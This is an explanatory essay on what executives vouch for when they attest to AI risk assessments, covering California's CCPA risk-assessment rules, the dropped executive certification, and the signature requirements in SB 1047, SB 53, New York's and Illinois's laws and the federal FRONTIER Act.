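# Executive attestation and sub-certification of AI risk assessments

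## What does an executive vouch for when signing an AI risk assessment?

An attestation is a formal statement by a named person that something is true, made to a regulator, a board or the public. Some laws and company policies on AI now require a senior executive to attest to a risk assessment, a documented judgment of what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is and what safeguards reduce it. An attestation is called a certification when a law or policy prescribes its form. This is different from certifying a product or a person's professional qualifications.

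The executive who makes the final attestation, the signer, has seldom done the assessment. The people who tested the system usually work several levels below the signer, and some may work for another company. The signer therefore depends on due diligence, the checking a signer does or arranges before signing. This may include collecting sub-certifications, which are signed statements that the signer relies on from subordinates or business units, each about its own area.

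Executive attestation and sub-certification come mostly from financial reporting, where the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required US chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts. The idea of applying them to AI is a few years old. *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of an AI accountability report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes financial audits as reviews of claims that management has already certified. It also relays a proposal from public comments that companies assess their own controls over AI risk every year and that auditors attest to the result. How well this approach works for AI depends on whether someone checking an AI system can find out as much as someone checking a set of accounts.

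### A lender with no loan officers

A lender might use software to decide loan applications without human involvement. An applicant enters their income and debts and requests $10,000. A model estimates the chance that the applicant will fail to repay, and the software approves or refuses the loan within seconds.

Lending of this kind is common. More than 100 banks and credit unions use Upstart's AI models, and the company reported that 91% of the loans made through its marketplace in the second quarter of 2026 were fully automated (Upstart, 2026). For a personal loan, "fully automated" means that Upstart needed no human involvement from the first rate request to the final funding. The percentage leaves out applicants who got no loan, and they are a large part of what a risk assessment ought to cover.

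California's privacy regulations define automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A system can still meet this definition when a person is part of the process. Wyrick's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* explains that human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A clerk who approves a queue of refusals without analysing them would probably not qualify.

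California's rule may not apply to this lender, because the state's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. Lending is still a useful example of how an assessment is put together, because US bank regulators have had written guidance on checking models since 2011.

### From the engineers to the signer

The current version of that guidance is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other bank regulators. It is not binding, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. But it covers the kind of statistical model that scores loan applications, and it explains fairly clearly who checks what.

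The engineers first write down what the model is for, choose the data, train the model and test it on loans it has not seen, including loans from a later period than the training data. Suppose they train it on loans made from 2019 to 2023 and test it on loans from 2024. If the model predicts that 4 borrowers in 100 will default and 4 in 100 do, that is good evidence that it was accurate for 2024. Somebody had to decide which years to use, which facts about applicants to include and what counts as a default. The regulators acknowledge that model development involves a good deal of this kind of subjective judgment, and a summary for executives is likely to leave out most of these decisions.

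A separate group then validates the model by examining its design and data and comparing its predictions with what borrowers later did. This comparison is incomplete because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the lender bought the software, the vendor may also withhold the code and training data.

The regulators want this stage to include "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to stay objective and the standing to get changes made. Standing is easy to overlook, but without it a validator can document faults well and still not get them fixed.

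A validated model still needs the kind of risk assessment that the executive signs. The regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a model could have low risk by that definition and still refuse people for unlawful reasons or use their data in ways they never expected. Privacy law focuses on the applicant. Colorado's rules, which the advertisers' association ANA reproduces in *Data Risk Assessments* (2024), call for a "genuine, thoughtful analysis" of the risks to consumers. At the lender, a compliance officer would typically prepare this analysis by asking the engineers what data the software uses, asking the lending staff what happens to people after a refusal, and recording the safeguards. Somebody then has to approve the document. The employment law firm Littler points out that California's rules require at least one approver to have the authority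 to take part in deciding whether the processing goes ahead.

The sub-certifications come next, if the lender uses them. The head of data science might sign a statement that the test results passed upward are complete, and the head of lending operations might sign one that the software now running is the version the engineers tested. In Baker McKenzie's *Now It's Personal*, Brian Hengesbaugh and Cristina Messerschmidt suggest that businesses facing California's rules consider such statements, modeled on those managers already sign for financial accounts. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, an older guide for chief executives, warns that junior managers' signatures do not replace diligence, and that applies equally here. Internal auditors may also look at the process, but they usually judge whether the checking is rigorous and follows policy rather than repeat it.

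The signer might receive only a ten-page summary, a few signed statements and an auditor's opinion, and may never have seen any test results in their original form.

### Three things a signature can assert

The lender's executive could now sign any of three quite different statements.

A process attestation states that the assessment was carried out as required. The signer needs to know what the rules demand, and that the right people did each part by the right date. Records can settle most of this, but it is harder to establish that nothing was left out. The lender might also run a fraud filter that rejects some applications before they reach the credit model, and nobody may have thought to assess it. A signer can rule that out only with a reliable inventory of the company's models. The attestation can also involve a judgment about quality. Under a standard like Colorado's, an afternoon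 of form-filling might not count as an assessment, so even saying "we did one" depends on how well it was done. Still, this is the most modest of the statements. A contributor to LexBlog, writing about the certification of cybersecurity audits in California, observed that the executive "is not promising perfection", only that the audit took place according to the regulations.

In an accuracy attestation, the signer states that the information submitted is true and correct. How hard this is depends almost entirely on what the submission contains. If the lender sends a regulator the number and dates of its assessments, the signer needs someone to check a file. If the lender claims that the software approves equally qualified men and women at the same rate, the signer, or someone the signer has reason to trust, has to know how the analysts defined "equally qualified", which applications they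 examined and whether the finding holds for the current version of the software.

Small changes in wording can change what an executive vouches for. "Our analysts found no gap in the 2024 applications" describes a test result and can be true even if a gap exists, while "There is no gap" is a claim about the software. If the submission includes the sentence "the remaining risk is low", anyone who swears that the submission is true also swears to that.

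That last sentence is a conclusion attestation, a statement that the system's risk is acceptable or below a stated level. The signer would need to know which harms are possible, how likely they are, how far the safeguards reduce them and whether the tests would have caught a serious fault. All of this has to hold for future applicants, in an economy that may have changed. The signer also needs a standard of what is acceptable, and to whom. Executives set a lender's tolerance for bad loans as part of their job, so the signer may be the person at the lender best placed to judge that. It is much less clear that the signer can say how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to the people refused. On the risk estimate itself, the Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators concede that material model risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

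Some of these statements can be true when others are false. Suppose the lender did its assessment on time, involved everyone it should have and reported every figure correctly, but all its data came from years of low unemployment. The process and accuracy attestations are both true. Then a recession arrives, and the model, which was built without data from one, approves thousands of people who cannot repay. An executive who signed only those two attestations said nothing false. One who also called the risk acceptable was wrong, and may have had no good grounds for that claim. A lender could also skip the assessment and still have harmless software, in which case the risk would be acceptable but a process attestation would be false.

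Rule-makers choose among these statements and sometimes change their choice while drafting. California's rule combines a process attestation with an accuracy attestation. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency dropped an earlier proposal under which an executive would have had to certify having "reviewed, understood, and approved" every assessment. A post by the law firm Kelley Kronenberg says executives certify that technical assessments of machine learning models are "completely accurate", which is much more than the agency describes.

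### Why a model is harder to vouch for than a ledger

A trained model cannot be checked the way an accountant traces a ledger entry back to an invoice, or the way an engineer works out what load a bridge will bear from its drawings and the known strength of steel. The model's developers choose the data and the training procedure, which then adjusts the model's parameters, the learned numbers inside it, until its predictions fit the past loans. Nobody writes down the rule the model ends up applying. Anyone with access can print every parameter, or run the model on a particular application and see the answer, but nobody can tell from the printout how the model will treat applications nobody has tested.

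AI systems range from credit scores that add up a dozen weighted facts, which are easy enough to understand, to large neural networks, which are not. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks arrive at their outputs, have found real structure inside them, some of which Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes, but they do not have a complete account of any large model. General-purpose models are also hard to predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by Computer Weekly, calls their behaviour "often difficult to predict, even for developers". A signer therefore relies heavily on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and which cover only the cases that somebody thought to try.

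Signing a risk assessment of an AI system is different from signing financial accounts that AI helped to prepare, though the two are easily confused. In *When AI Writes the Number*, Sampath (2026) worries about a finance chief who certifies accounts after a model has proposed some of the entries. One of Sampath's clients had automated its payment approvals. Every transaction met the system's rules, but the underlying payment data was wrong, so the company overpaid some vendors and underpaid others. An executive who signed the accounts because of those approvals would have relied on a rules check that did not detect the errors in the data.

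That could happen with a risk assessment too. But in Sampath's case the executive signs for the company's finances, and the AI is one of the tools that produced the figures. In a risk assessment, the AI system itself is being assessed. Our lender might face both problems with a single model if its finance chief uses the model's predictions to estimate future loan losses. If that estimate is too low, the missed repayments will eventually show up in the books. But if the model wrongly refuses a creditworthy applicant, there is no missed repayment or accounting error, so the lender may never find out.

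Whether executives can vouch for an AI risk assessment therefore depends on what they are stating about it. A signer might have good grounds for saying that the assessment took place, weaker grounds for saying that its information is correct, and perhaps none for saying that the risk is acceptable. What checking could give a signer good grounds for each statement, and is there one for which no available checking is enough?

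## What must executives attest to under California's privacy rules?

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 gives Californians rights over the personal information that businesses hold about them. The California Privacy Protection Agency writes the detailed rules under the act. Its board adopted a large new set of rules in July 2025, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Sections 7150 to 7157 of the agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover risk assessments.

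Under these sections, an executive attests that the business conducted its risk assessments and that the information it sent the agency about them is true and correct. The sections do not require the executive to read the assessments in full or to state that any system's risk is acceptable. Several published summaries describe a stricter rule that the agency proposed in 2024 and then dropped.

### Which uses trigger an assessment

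A business must assess the risks before it starts any of six kinds of processing. Two of them, selling or sharing personal information and processing sensitive personal information, need not involve AI. Sensitive information includes health data, precise location and anything about a person the business knows is under 16. Routine uses of employees' sensitive data, such as running payroll, are exempt.

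A business must also do an assessment if it uses ADMT for a "significant decision," which is one that provides or denies someone lending, housing, education, healthcare, or work and pay. The agency gives the example of an employer that videotapes job interviews and lets emotion-recognition software decide whom to hire. An assessment is also required if a business uses automated processing to infer traits such as health or reliability from systematic observation of job applicants, students or workers. The same requirement applies if it infers such traits from a person's presence at a sensitive location, such as a clinic, a food pantry or a place of worship.

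The last trigger applies when a business processes personal information that it intends to use to train ADMT for significant decisions, or to train facial recognition, emotion recognition or similar technology. "Intends to use" includes permitting others to use the technology in this way, or advertising that use.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) went further. It would have required an assessment from any business training AI "capable of being used" for such purposes, for making deepfakes or for running generative models such as large language models. The agency then removed the references to deepfakes and generative models and added the test of intent. So a company does not set off the training trigger just by training a chatbot on personal information. It probably would if it let its customers use the chatbot to reject job applicants with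 no human involved.

The phrase "no human involved" can determine whether a company owes an assessment. The lender in the earlier example may fall outside the CCPA, so a better example is a retailer that receives 50,000 job applications a year and uses software to reject most of them. If recruiters actually review each case, the software is not ADMT and its use in hiring needs no assessment on that ground, but an assessment is required if they approve rejections 200 at a time without looking. The requirement could therefore depend on how recruiters work when they are busy, which the executive who files is unlikely to see.

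This would have mattered less under the 2024 draft, which also counted software as ADMT if its output was a key factor in a human's decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's summary of comments on its revised text includes an objection that even the narrower definition could cover nearly all automated processes, including routine ones, which voters had not intended when they approved the ballot measure that amended the CCPA.

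### What the assessment must contain

An assessment is meant to determine whether the risks to people's privacy outweigh the benefits of the processing to them, the business and the public. Section 7152 lists what a business has to identify, and most of it goes into a written risk assessment report. The retailer's report would have to state a specific purpose for the processing ("to improve our services" is too vague), the categories of personal information involved and the minimum the software needs. It would also cover how the retailer collects the information and how long it keeps it, roughly how many people the processing affects, what the retailer tells them and which outside companies receive the data.

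For ADMT that makes significant decisions, the report must also explain the technology's logic, including its assumptions and limitations, and how the business will use the output. Explaining the logic is the part most likely to cause trouble with a machine learning model, because a developer can describe the training data, the kind of model and the facts about an applicant that it uses, but perhaps not the rule it ends up applying. The regulations do not specify how detailed the explanation of the logic must be.

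The report then lists the planned safeguards and records whether the business will go ahead. As part of the assessment, the business must also identify the benefits, the harms, and the sources and causes of those harms, but it does not have to include any of these in the report. The California Privacy Protection Agency explained in its Final Statement of Reasons that it dropped this documentation requirement "to simplify implementation for businesses at this time," a phrase it repeats throughout the document.

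It is strange that a California business can meet the minimum with a risk assessment report that lists encryption, staff training and access controls without naming the harms these measures are meant to address. Many businesses will write the harms down anyway, because other laws require it or because their lawyers want a record. A business that does not would have difficulty showing later that it weighed any harms.

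The final text also dropped several AI-specific requirements from the draft. The draft would have required a business using ADMT to state whether it had evaluated the technology to make sure it worked as intended and did not discriminate, what it did to keep the data accurate and representative, and how far each safeguard reduced each harm. The final text lists policies and training to prevent unlawful discrimination only as an example of a safeguard that a business may consider. The retailer could therefore complete an assessment without testing whether its software rejects older applicants more often, although other laws might give it good reason to run that test.

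### Who contributes and who approves

The business must include in the risk assessment the employees whose duties involve the processing. At the retailer, that would probably mean the recruiters and whoever set up the software. The business may also include outside experts, vendors and consumer groups, but does not have to. The 2024 draft would also have required the people involved to make good-faith efforts to disclose all the necessary facts, and not to misrepresent any, but the final text omits this requirement. A business can recover some of that protection by collecting sub-certifications, which the rules do not require but some lawyers advise.

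If the retailer bought its software, it also depends on the vendor. A business that trained ADMT on personal information and supplies it for significant decisions must give the customer "all facts available" to the business that the customer needs for its own assessment. The word "available" was added to the draft, so this rule does not require a vendor that never tested for age bias to run a test.

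The report must name everyone who provided information and everyone who reviewed or approved it, except lawyers who gave legal advice. Someone with a say in whether the processing goes ahead must approve the report. At the retailer, that might be the head of human resources, while the chief privacy officer files with the state. One person can do both, though the rules don't require it, and only the person who files makes a declaration under penalty of perjury.

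The agency also softened the consequence of an unfavorable assessment. Under the draft, a business "must not process" personal information for any of the listed activities if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. Section 7154 now describes restricting or prohibiting such processing as the goal of a risk assessment, as the CCPA itself does. A separate rule still requires a business's use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose, so a business that found serious harm and continued processing could still violate that rule.

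### What the executive files

The business does not routinely send its reports to the agency. What it submits, through the agency's website, is much shorter:

1. the name of the business and a contact person
2. the period the filing covers, by month and year
3. the number of risk assessments the business conducted or updated in that period, in total and for each of the six triggers
4. whether those assessments involved each of the categories of personal and sensitive information that the CCPA lists
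5. the attestation
6. the name and title of the person submitting the information, and the date

The retailer might report four assessments, one of them for ADMT, and answer yes or no for each category of information. The agency would not learn from this that the ADMT screens job applicants, who made it, or how many people it rejects. The counts will also be hard to compare across companies, because a business may cover similar activities with one assessment.

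The person who submits the filing must be a member of the executive management team who is directly responsible for the business's compliance with the risk-assessment rules. They must also have the authority to submit the information and "sufficient knowledge of the business's risk assessment to provide accurate information." The regulations do not define "executive management team," so a company has some room to choose. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, advises businesses to identify these executives and make sure they know enough to submit accurately. But the rule requires only enough knowledge to make the filing accurate, and an executive can accurately submit a filing made up of counts and categories without a deep understanding of how the retailer's software works.

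The attestation has two sentences. In the first, the executive attests that they meet these qualifications and that "the business has conducted a risk assessment for the processing activities" in section 7150 during the period covered. In the second, the executive declares under penalty of perjury that "the risk assessment information submitted is true and correct."

The first sentence is harder to be sure of. Suppose the retailer's recruiters approve rejections in bulk, but human resources believes they review each one, so nobody has assessed the software. The retailer correctly reports that it did no assessments for ADMT. But the statement that the business conducted a risk assessment for the activities that need one looks false. A lawyer for the executive could argue that the sentence refers only to the assessments counted in the filing, and the text does not clearly rule this out. If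 it refers to every activity that needs an assessment, the executive is vouching for the completeness of the company's inventory, which is considerably more than checking a total.

It is also unclear whether the penalty of perjury applies to that first sentence. Grammatically, it applies only to the second. But section 7157 lists the attestation as "risk assessment information," so an executive who declares that information true has arguably declared the attestation true as well. A cautious executive would assume so, though an honest mistake is not perjury.

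A business has until December 31, 2027 to assess processing that it started before the rules took effect and still carries on. If the retailer's software has been running since 2024, it can keep rejecting people until then without an assessment, but anything the retailer starts now needs an assessment first. The filing for assessments conducted in 2026 and 2027 is due by April 1, 2028. After that, filings are due by April 1 following any year in which the business conducted assessments. The business must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change, such as a new purpose or a change that makes the likely harms worse.

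### The certification that the agency dropped

The 2024 draft would have required the highest-ranking executive responsible for overseeing risk-assessment compliance to submit the filing. The executive would have attested that they had "reviewed, understood, and approved" the business's risk assessments and that the business started each activity only after assessing it. The business would also have sent the agency an abridged version of every assessment, with a plain-language account of the activity's purpose and safeguards.

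This would have come close to a conclusion attestation, because the draft also banned processing whose risks outweigh its benefits. If an executive had approved the assessment of the hiring software and the company had then used it, the executive could hardly have claimed to have no view on whether the risk was worth taking.

There is a reasonable case for making an executive certify an understanding of the assessments, since it would have obliged one senior person to read them and made it difficult for that person to plead ignorance afterwards. But a large company might have dozens of assessments, some of them about models that its own engineers only partly understand, and an executive who has to certify an understanding of all of them may sign without having it. It is also hard to test whether an executive has "understood" an assessment.

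The California Privacy Protection Agency dropped the executive's certification, saying that the final version balances simpler implementation against "accountability at the highest levels of the business." It deleted the abridged assessments after commenters asked it to reduce the time and money that a filing would take. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected to the draft regulations more broadly, arguing that they exceeded the agency's authority and encroached on the work of the legislature and the governor (CalChamber 2025). The agency also acted on some comments that favored stronger requirements. For example, it now requires a business to tell people how it will make a decision about them if they opt out of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). But in explaining why it dropped the certification, the agency does not discuss any comment in favor of keeping it.

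Unlike the draft, the final text requires the executive to make the certification under penalty of perjury. The agency explained that the threat can deter people from submitting untrue or incomplete information. It also removed the signature, again to simplify the filing. The executive now attests to much less but faces a heavier penalty for lying. The attestation should make the counts more reliable, but it gives the public no new reason to trust the retailer's hiring software.

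The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) quotes the agency's chair, Jennifer Urban, describing the rules as the strongest privacy protections in the country and "responsive to the realities of business implementation." On the executive's role, the rules seem to put business realities ahead of strong privacy protection.

### Summaries that describe a different rule

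Online guidance on these rules may be out of date. Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements* still says that an executive must attest to having reviewed, understood and approved the assessments, which was true of the 2024 draft but not of the final rule.

Section 7152 of the final rule requires someone with decision-making authority to review and approve the final assessment document, and section 7157 requires an executive to attest to the filing. Neither requires an executive to certify the assessment. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI, Cyber Audits, and Risk Governance*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, incorrectly states that a senior executive must certify the document. It may have combined the two requirements.

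JD Supra's *California Risk Assessments* lists a description of the activity and its safeguards among the things a business must submit. The draft's abridged assessments would have included these, but the final filing does not. According to Skadden's *California’s Risk Assessment and Cybersecurity Audit Certification Requirements* (2026), a senior officer signs certified summaries under penalty of perjury. The perjury detail is correct, but the claim about the signature is wrong. Skadden also lists targeted advertising and profiling that risks financial or physical harm as triggers, but section 7150 lists neither in those terms.

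The executive attests that the company conducted a risk assessment for the listed activities, as BCLP's *Risk Assessments Under the CCPA* explains. The company sends the agency summary information, as Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026) describes.

PYMNTS's *California's New CCPA Rules Bring Corporate Accountability to the Individual Level* (2025) describes a shift to "a personal legal responsibility borne by named executives." That claim is hard to judge, because an executive who knowingly files false information does take a personal risk, but the duties to assess, document and update all fall on the business.

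An executive misled by one of these summaries might do more checking than the law requires, which would be fine. The mistake is worse for people who rely on the attestation. A job applicant or investor who believes a named executive has certified the assessment would think someone senior had vouched for the retailer's software, but the filing contains no such statement.

### How the cybersecurity certification differs

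The same regulations require some businesses to complete an annual cybersecurity audit, which an executive must also certify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025) treats the two duties separately, and readers should too, because the attestations rest on different work even though the executives who sign them need nearly identical qualifications.

The auditor may be an employee of the business, but must be free of its influence and must not have helped build or run the security program under review. If the auditor is internal, the highest-ranking auditor must report to an executive who is not directly responsible for that program. The audit covers up to 18 components, from encryption to disaster recovery plans. Each finding must rest on specific evidence, such as documents, samples, tests and interviews, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions.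 The lead auditor signs a statement to that effect.

Risk assessments have no equivalent requirements. The business assesses itself, can rely on what its own managers say, and then attests that it did the assessment. If the retailer's recruiters say they review every rejection, sections 7150 to 7157 don't require anyone independent to check a sample.

The cybersecurity certification is mostly a process attestation. The executive states that the business completed the audit, and could truthfully sign even if the auditor found serious gaps. But the executive must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that the business made no attempt to influence the auditor's decisions. That declaration covers anything managers might have said to the auditor over the course of a year, so an executive can hardly make it truthfully without asking them. In this respect, it is more demanding than anything in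 the risk-assessment filing. Businesses with more than $100 million in annual revenue must finish their first audit report by April 1, 2028, and smaller ones follow in 2029 and 2030.

The California Privacy Protection Agency also retreated from its draft audit rule, which would have required a board member to certify that they had reviewed and understood the audit's findings. It replaced the board member with an executive, a change it attributes to commenters who opposed involving boards. It also removed the board from the risk-assessment rules, where the draft had only asked a business to record the date of any board review. The agency can still involve a board in individual cases, as it did when it required board review in its order against PlayOn, a school-sports ticketing and streaming company, but such an order binds only the company that receives it.

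### What the agency can check

No business has to file an attestation before April 2028, so the agency will probably have few to examine until then. But the agency or the state's attorney general may demand the reports themselves at any time, and the business then has 30 calendar days to hand them over, up from ten business days in the draft. If the retailer introduced its software in 2026, it should already have a report to produce.

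The filings could still help the agency decide whom to ask. From January 1, 2027, a business that uses ADMT for significant decisions must tell people so beforehand. A company that notifies job applicants about its ADMT and later reports no ADMT assessments has either filed the assessment under the wrong heading or never done one. The agency could find such cases without knowing how the software works. It would have much more trouble finding the retailer that wrongly believes its recruiters are reviewing the rejections, because that retailer would send no notice and report no assessment, so its paperwork would be consistent.

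The agency has shown that it will penalize companies under the older rules. Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025) reports a $1.35 million settlement with Tractor Supply, a retail chain. It also reports that hundreds of investigations and enforcement actions were in progress at the time, many against businesses that did not yet know about them. The Tractor Supply settlement came before the risk-assessment rules took effect, so it does not show how the agency will treat a false attestation. An early case would more likely concern a missing or empty report, which is far easier to prove than an executive's state of mind.

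## Which other AI rules put a named person behind a risk assessment?

California's privacy filing is unusual in requiring an executive to vouch for anything. The state's law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, holds them responsible for misleading statements about risk but does not require an executive to sign their risk statements. New York and Illinois seem to have done the same. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a senior officer's signature, but the governor vetoed it. The main federal bill of 2026 would require several signatures, all from people outside the company. Rules that require someone inside the company to sign for an AI system's safety are easier to find in Europe and China.

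To compare these rules, suppose a developer tests a model in March and finds that it gives no real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The engineers then train the model further, and the new version does give such help. The company releases the new version in May with a report that repeats the March result. The report is wrong even though nobody lied, because nobody asked which version the testers had used.

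### The officer's statement in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have required a developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a statement of compliance. The developer would have had to send the statement to the state's attorney general within 30 days of a model's first release and annually after that. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It dealt with "critical harms," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers would also have had to write a safety protocol, test each model before release and hire an outside auditor every year.

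The statement had to assess the critical harms the model might cause, and the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them even if everyone followed it. It also had to describe how the signer had verified compliance, including what they had read, what testing supported the statement and which third parties they had relied on.

The requirement that signers describe their own checking may be the best idea in any of these rules. In California's privacy filing, an executive swears that the information is true, but the state does not learn how the executive knows. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have seen that a chief technology officer had read only a four-page memo. Having to describe their checking also gives officers a reason to do some. In the example, the officer would have had to describe the March tests, and someone might then have noticed the date.

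SB 1047 also came close to requiring a conclusion attestation. The officer would have attested to compliance with a section that, among other things, banned releasing any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and so would have indirectly vouched that the risk was not unreasonable. But the same statement had to discuss how the protocol might fall short. An honest officer could have written that the company had complied but that this might not be enough, which is easier to believe than an unqualified assurance about a model nobody fully understands.

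### How the perjury clause disappeared

The California Legislature's July 2024 version of the bill had called the same document a certification and required the officer to sign it under penalty of perjury. Opponents emphasized the perjury penalty. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software."

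That was wrong. A perjury conviction in California requires proof that the person willfully stated as true something they knew was false, so the officer in the example would have been safe. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury. Brookings also mentions a more reasonable worry, that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause against a company. Convictions are rare because intent is so hard to prove, but an investigation can damage a company even without a conviction.

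Wiener removed the perjury clause from SB 1047 in August. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's supporters in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, said the bill now imposed "no new criminal liability" and relied on existing law about false documents submitted to public agencies. Brookings suggests the change might not have mattered much because people are seldom convicted of perjury. That seems right about convictions, but it is harder to say how many officers would have read more carefully if they had been signing under penalty of perjury.

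Another August amendment, which Brookings says Anthropic requested, probably mattered more. The July version allowed civil penalties whether or not a violation harmed anyone, but the final version allowed them against a developer only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations it was 30%. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximums would be $20 million and $60 million. If an officer signed a careless statement about a model that never hurt or endangered anyone, the developer would have owed no civil penalty, although the attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction. The bill set no separate penalty for the officer.

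Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their use, so we can infer little from the veto about whether he objected to the signature requirement.

### SB 53 and the states that followed

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new model. It does not include the earlier bill's officer statement. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether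 they follow their own frameworks.

SB 53 makes an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances." A statement has to meet both conditions. In the example, the developer acted in good faith, but a court could easily find it unreasonable to describe a model using tests of an earlier version. So SB 53 can penalize a company for carelessness, which gives its lawyers a reason to insist on checking. The company decides who does the checking, and no executive has to sign the result.

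The exception was a late addition. A California Assembly committee analysis lists it among amendments that also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Frontier companies have much of the expertise, so the state relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. An officer's signature would fit this arrangement, but SB 53 does not require one.

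Ziosi and colleagues add that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the New York law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

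Neither law appears to require an officer to sign a risk assessment. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have required each large developer to designate senior personnel to be responsible for compliance. This is weaker than requiring a signature, because employees would know whom to go to with a problem, but that person would never have to commit to a particular claim in writing. New York could still go further in practice. The office that will run the law is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already requires the chief executives of banks and insurers to sign an annual statement about their cybersecurity.

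### Whose signatures the FRONTIER Act requires

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23, 2026. The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act.

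The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer's duties grow with its size. Any company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report with each new model, including its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a risk framework, follow it and have it audited annually. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department.

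None of this requires an officer of the developer to certify anything. Section 4 instead forbids a developer to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" in a transparency report or to knowingly convey a false impression. The bill adds almost the same good-faith exception as California's SB 53, but the exception seems to add little here, since people seldom say in good faith what they know to be inaccurate. The developer in the example didn't know that its report was wrong, so it would not have broken this rule, however careless it was. The bill therefore gives more protection than SB 53 to a developer that avoids finding out whether its report is accurate.

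The ban also covers only transparency reports. About every three months, large developers would have to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but section 4 doesn't ban false statements in those summaries. An employee who falsified one could still be prosecuted under a general federal statute against knowingly and willfully lying to a federal agency about something material.

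The first certifying signature is the lead auditor's, on the results of the annual audit. The audit must mainly establish whether the developer "substantially complied" with its own framework. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for the framework. SB 1047 had an almost identical clause. The federal drafters kept the auditor's signature and the assessment of senior staff but left out the chief technology officer's statement. An auditor could therefore usefully report that the head of safety has no power to delay a release, but the head of safety would not have to sign anything.

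For the largest developers, the verification organization reports at least every six months. Its lead partner certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the organization was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the regulations. This is both an accuracy attestation and a process attestation. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will carry out any recommended fixes. Within another week, the partner must sign an opinion on whether those actions are adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation."

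Under the bill's definition, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The opinion is therefore a conclusion attestation. An outsider might have to judge whether faster drug discovery is worth a small chance of a mass-casualty attack, which no existing profession trains people to do. But someone already makes this judgment whenever a company releases such a model, and the people who make it usually have a financial interest in the answer.

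The developer must then report to the Commerce Department. The report must include the email address and telephone number of the verifier's lead partner, but it does not have to name anyone at the developer. The only people the developer must identify in its separate registration statement are its major owners and three points of contact, and the primary contact's stated responsibility is to receive inquiries.

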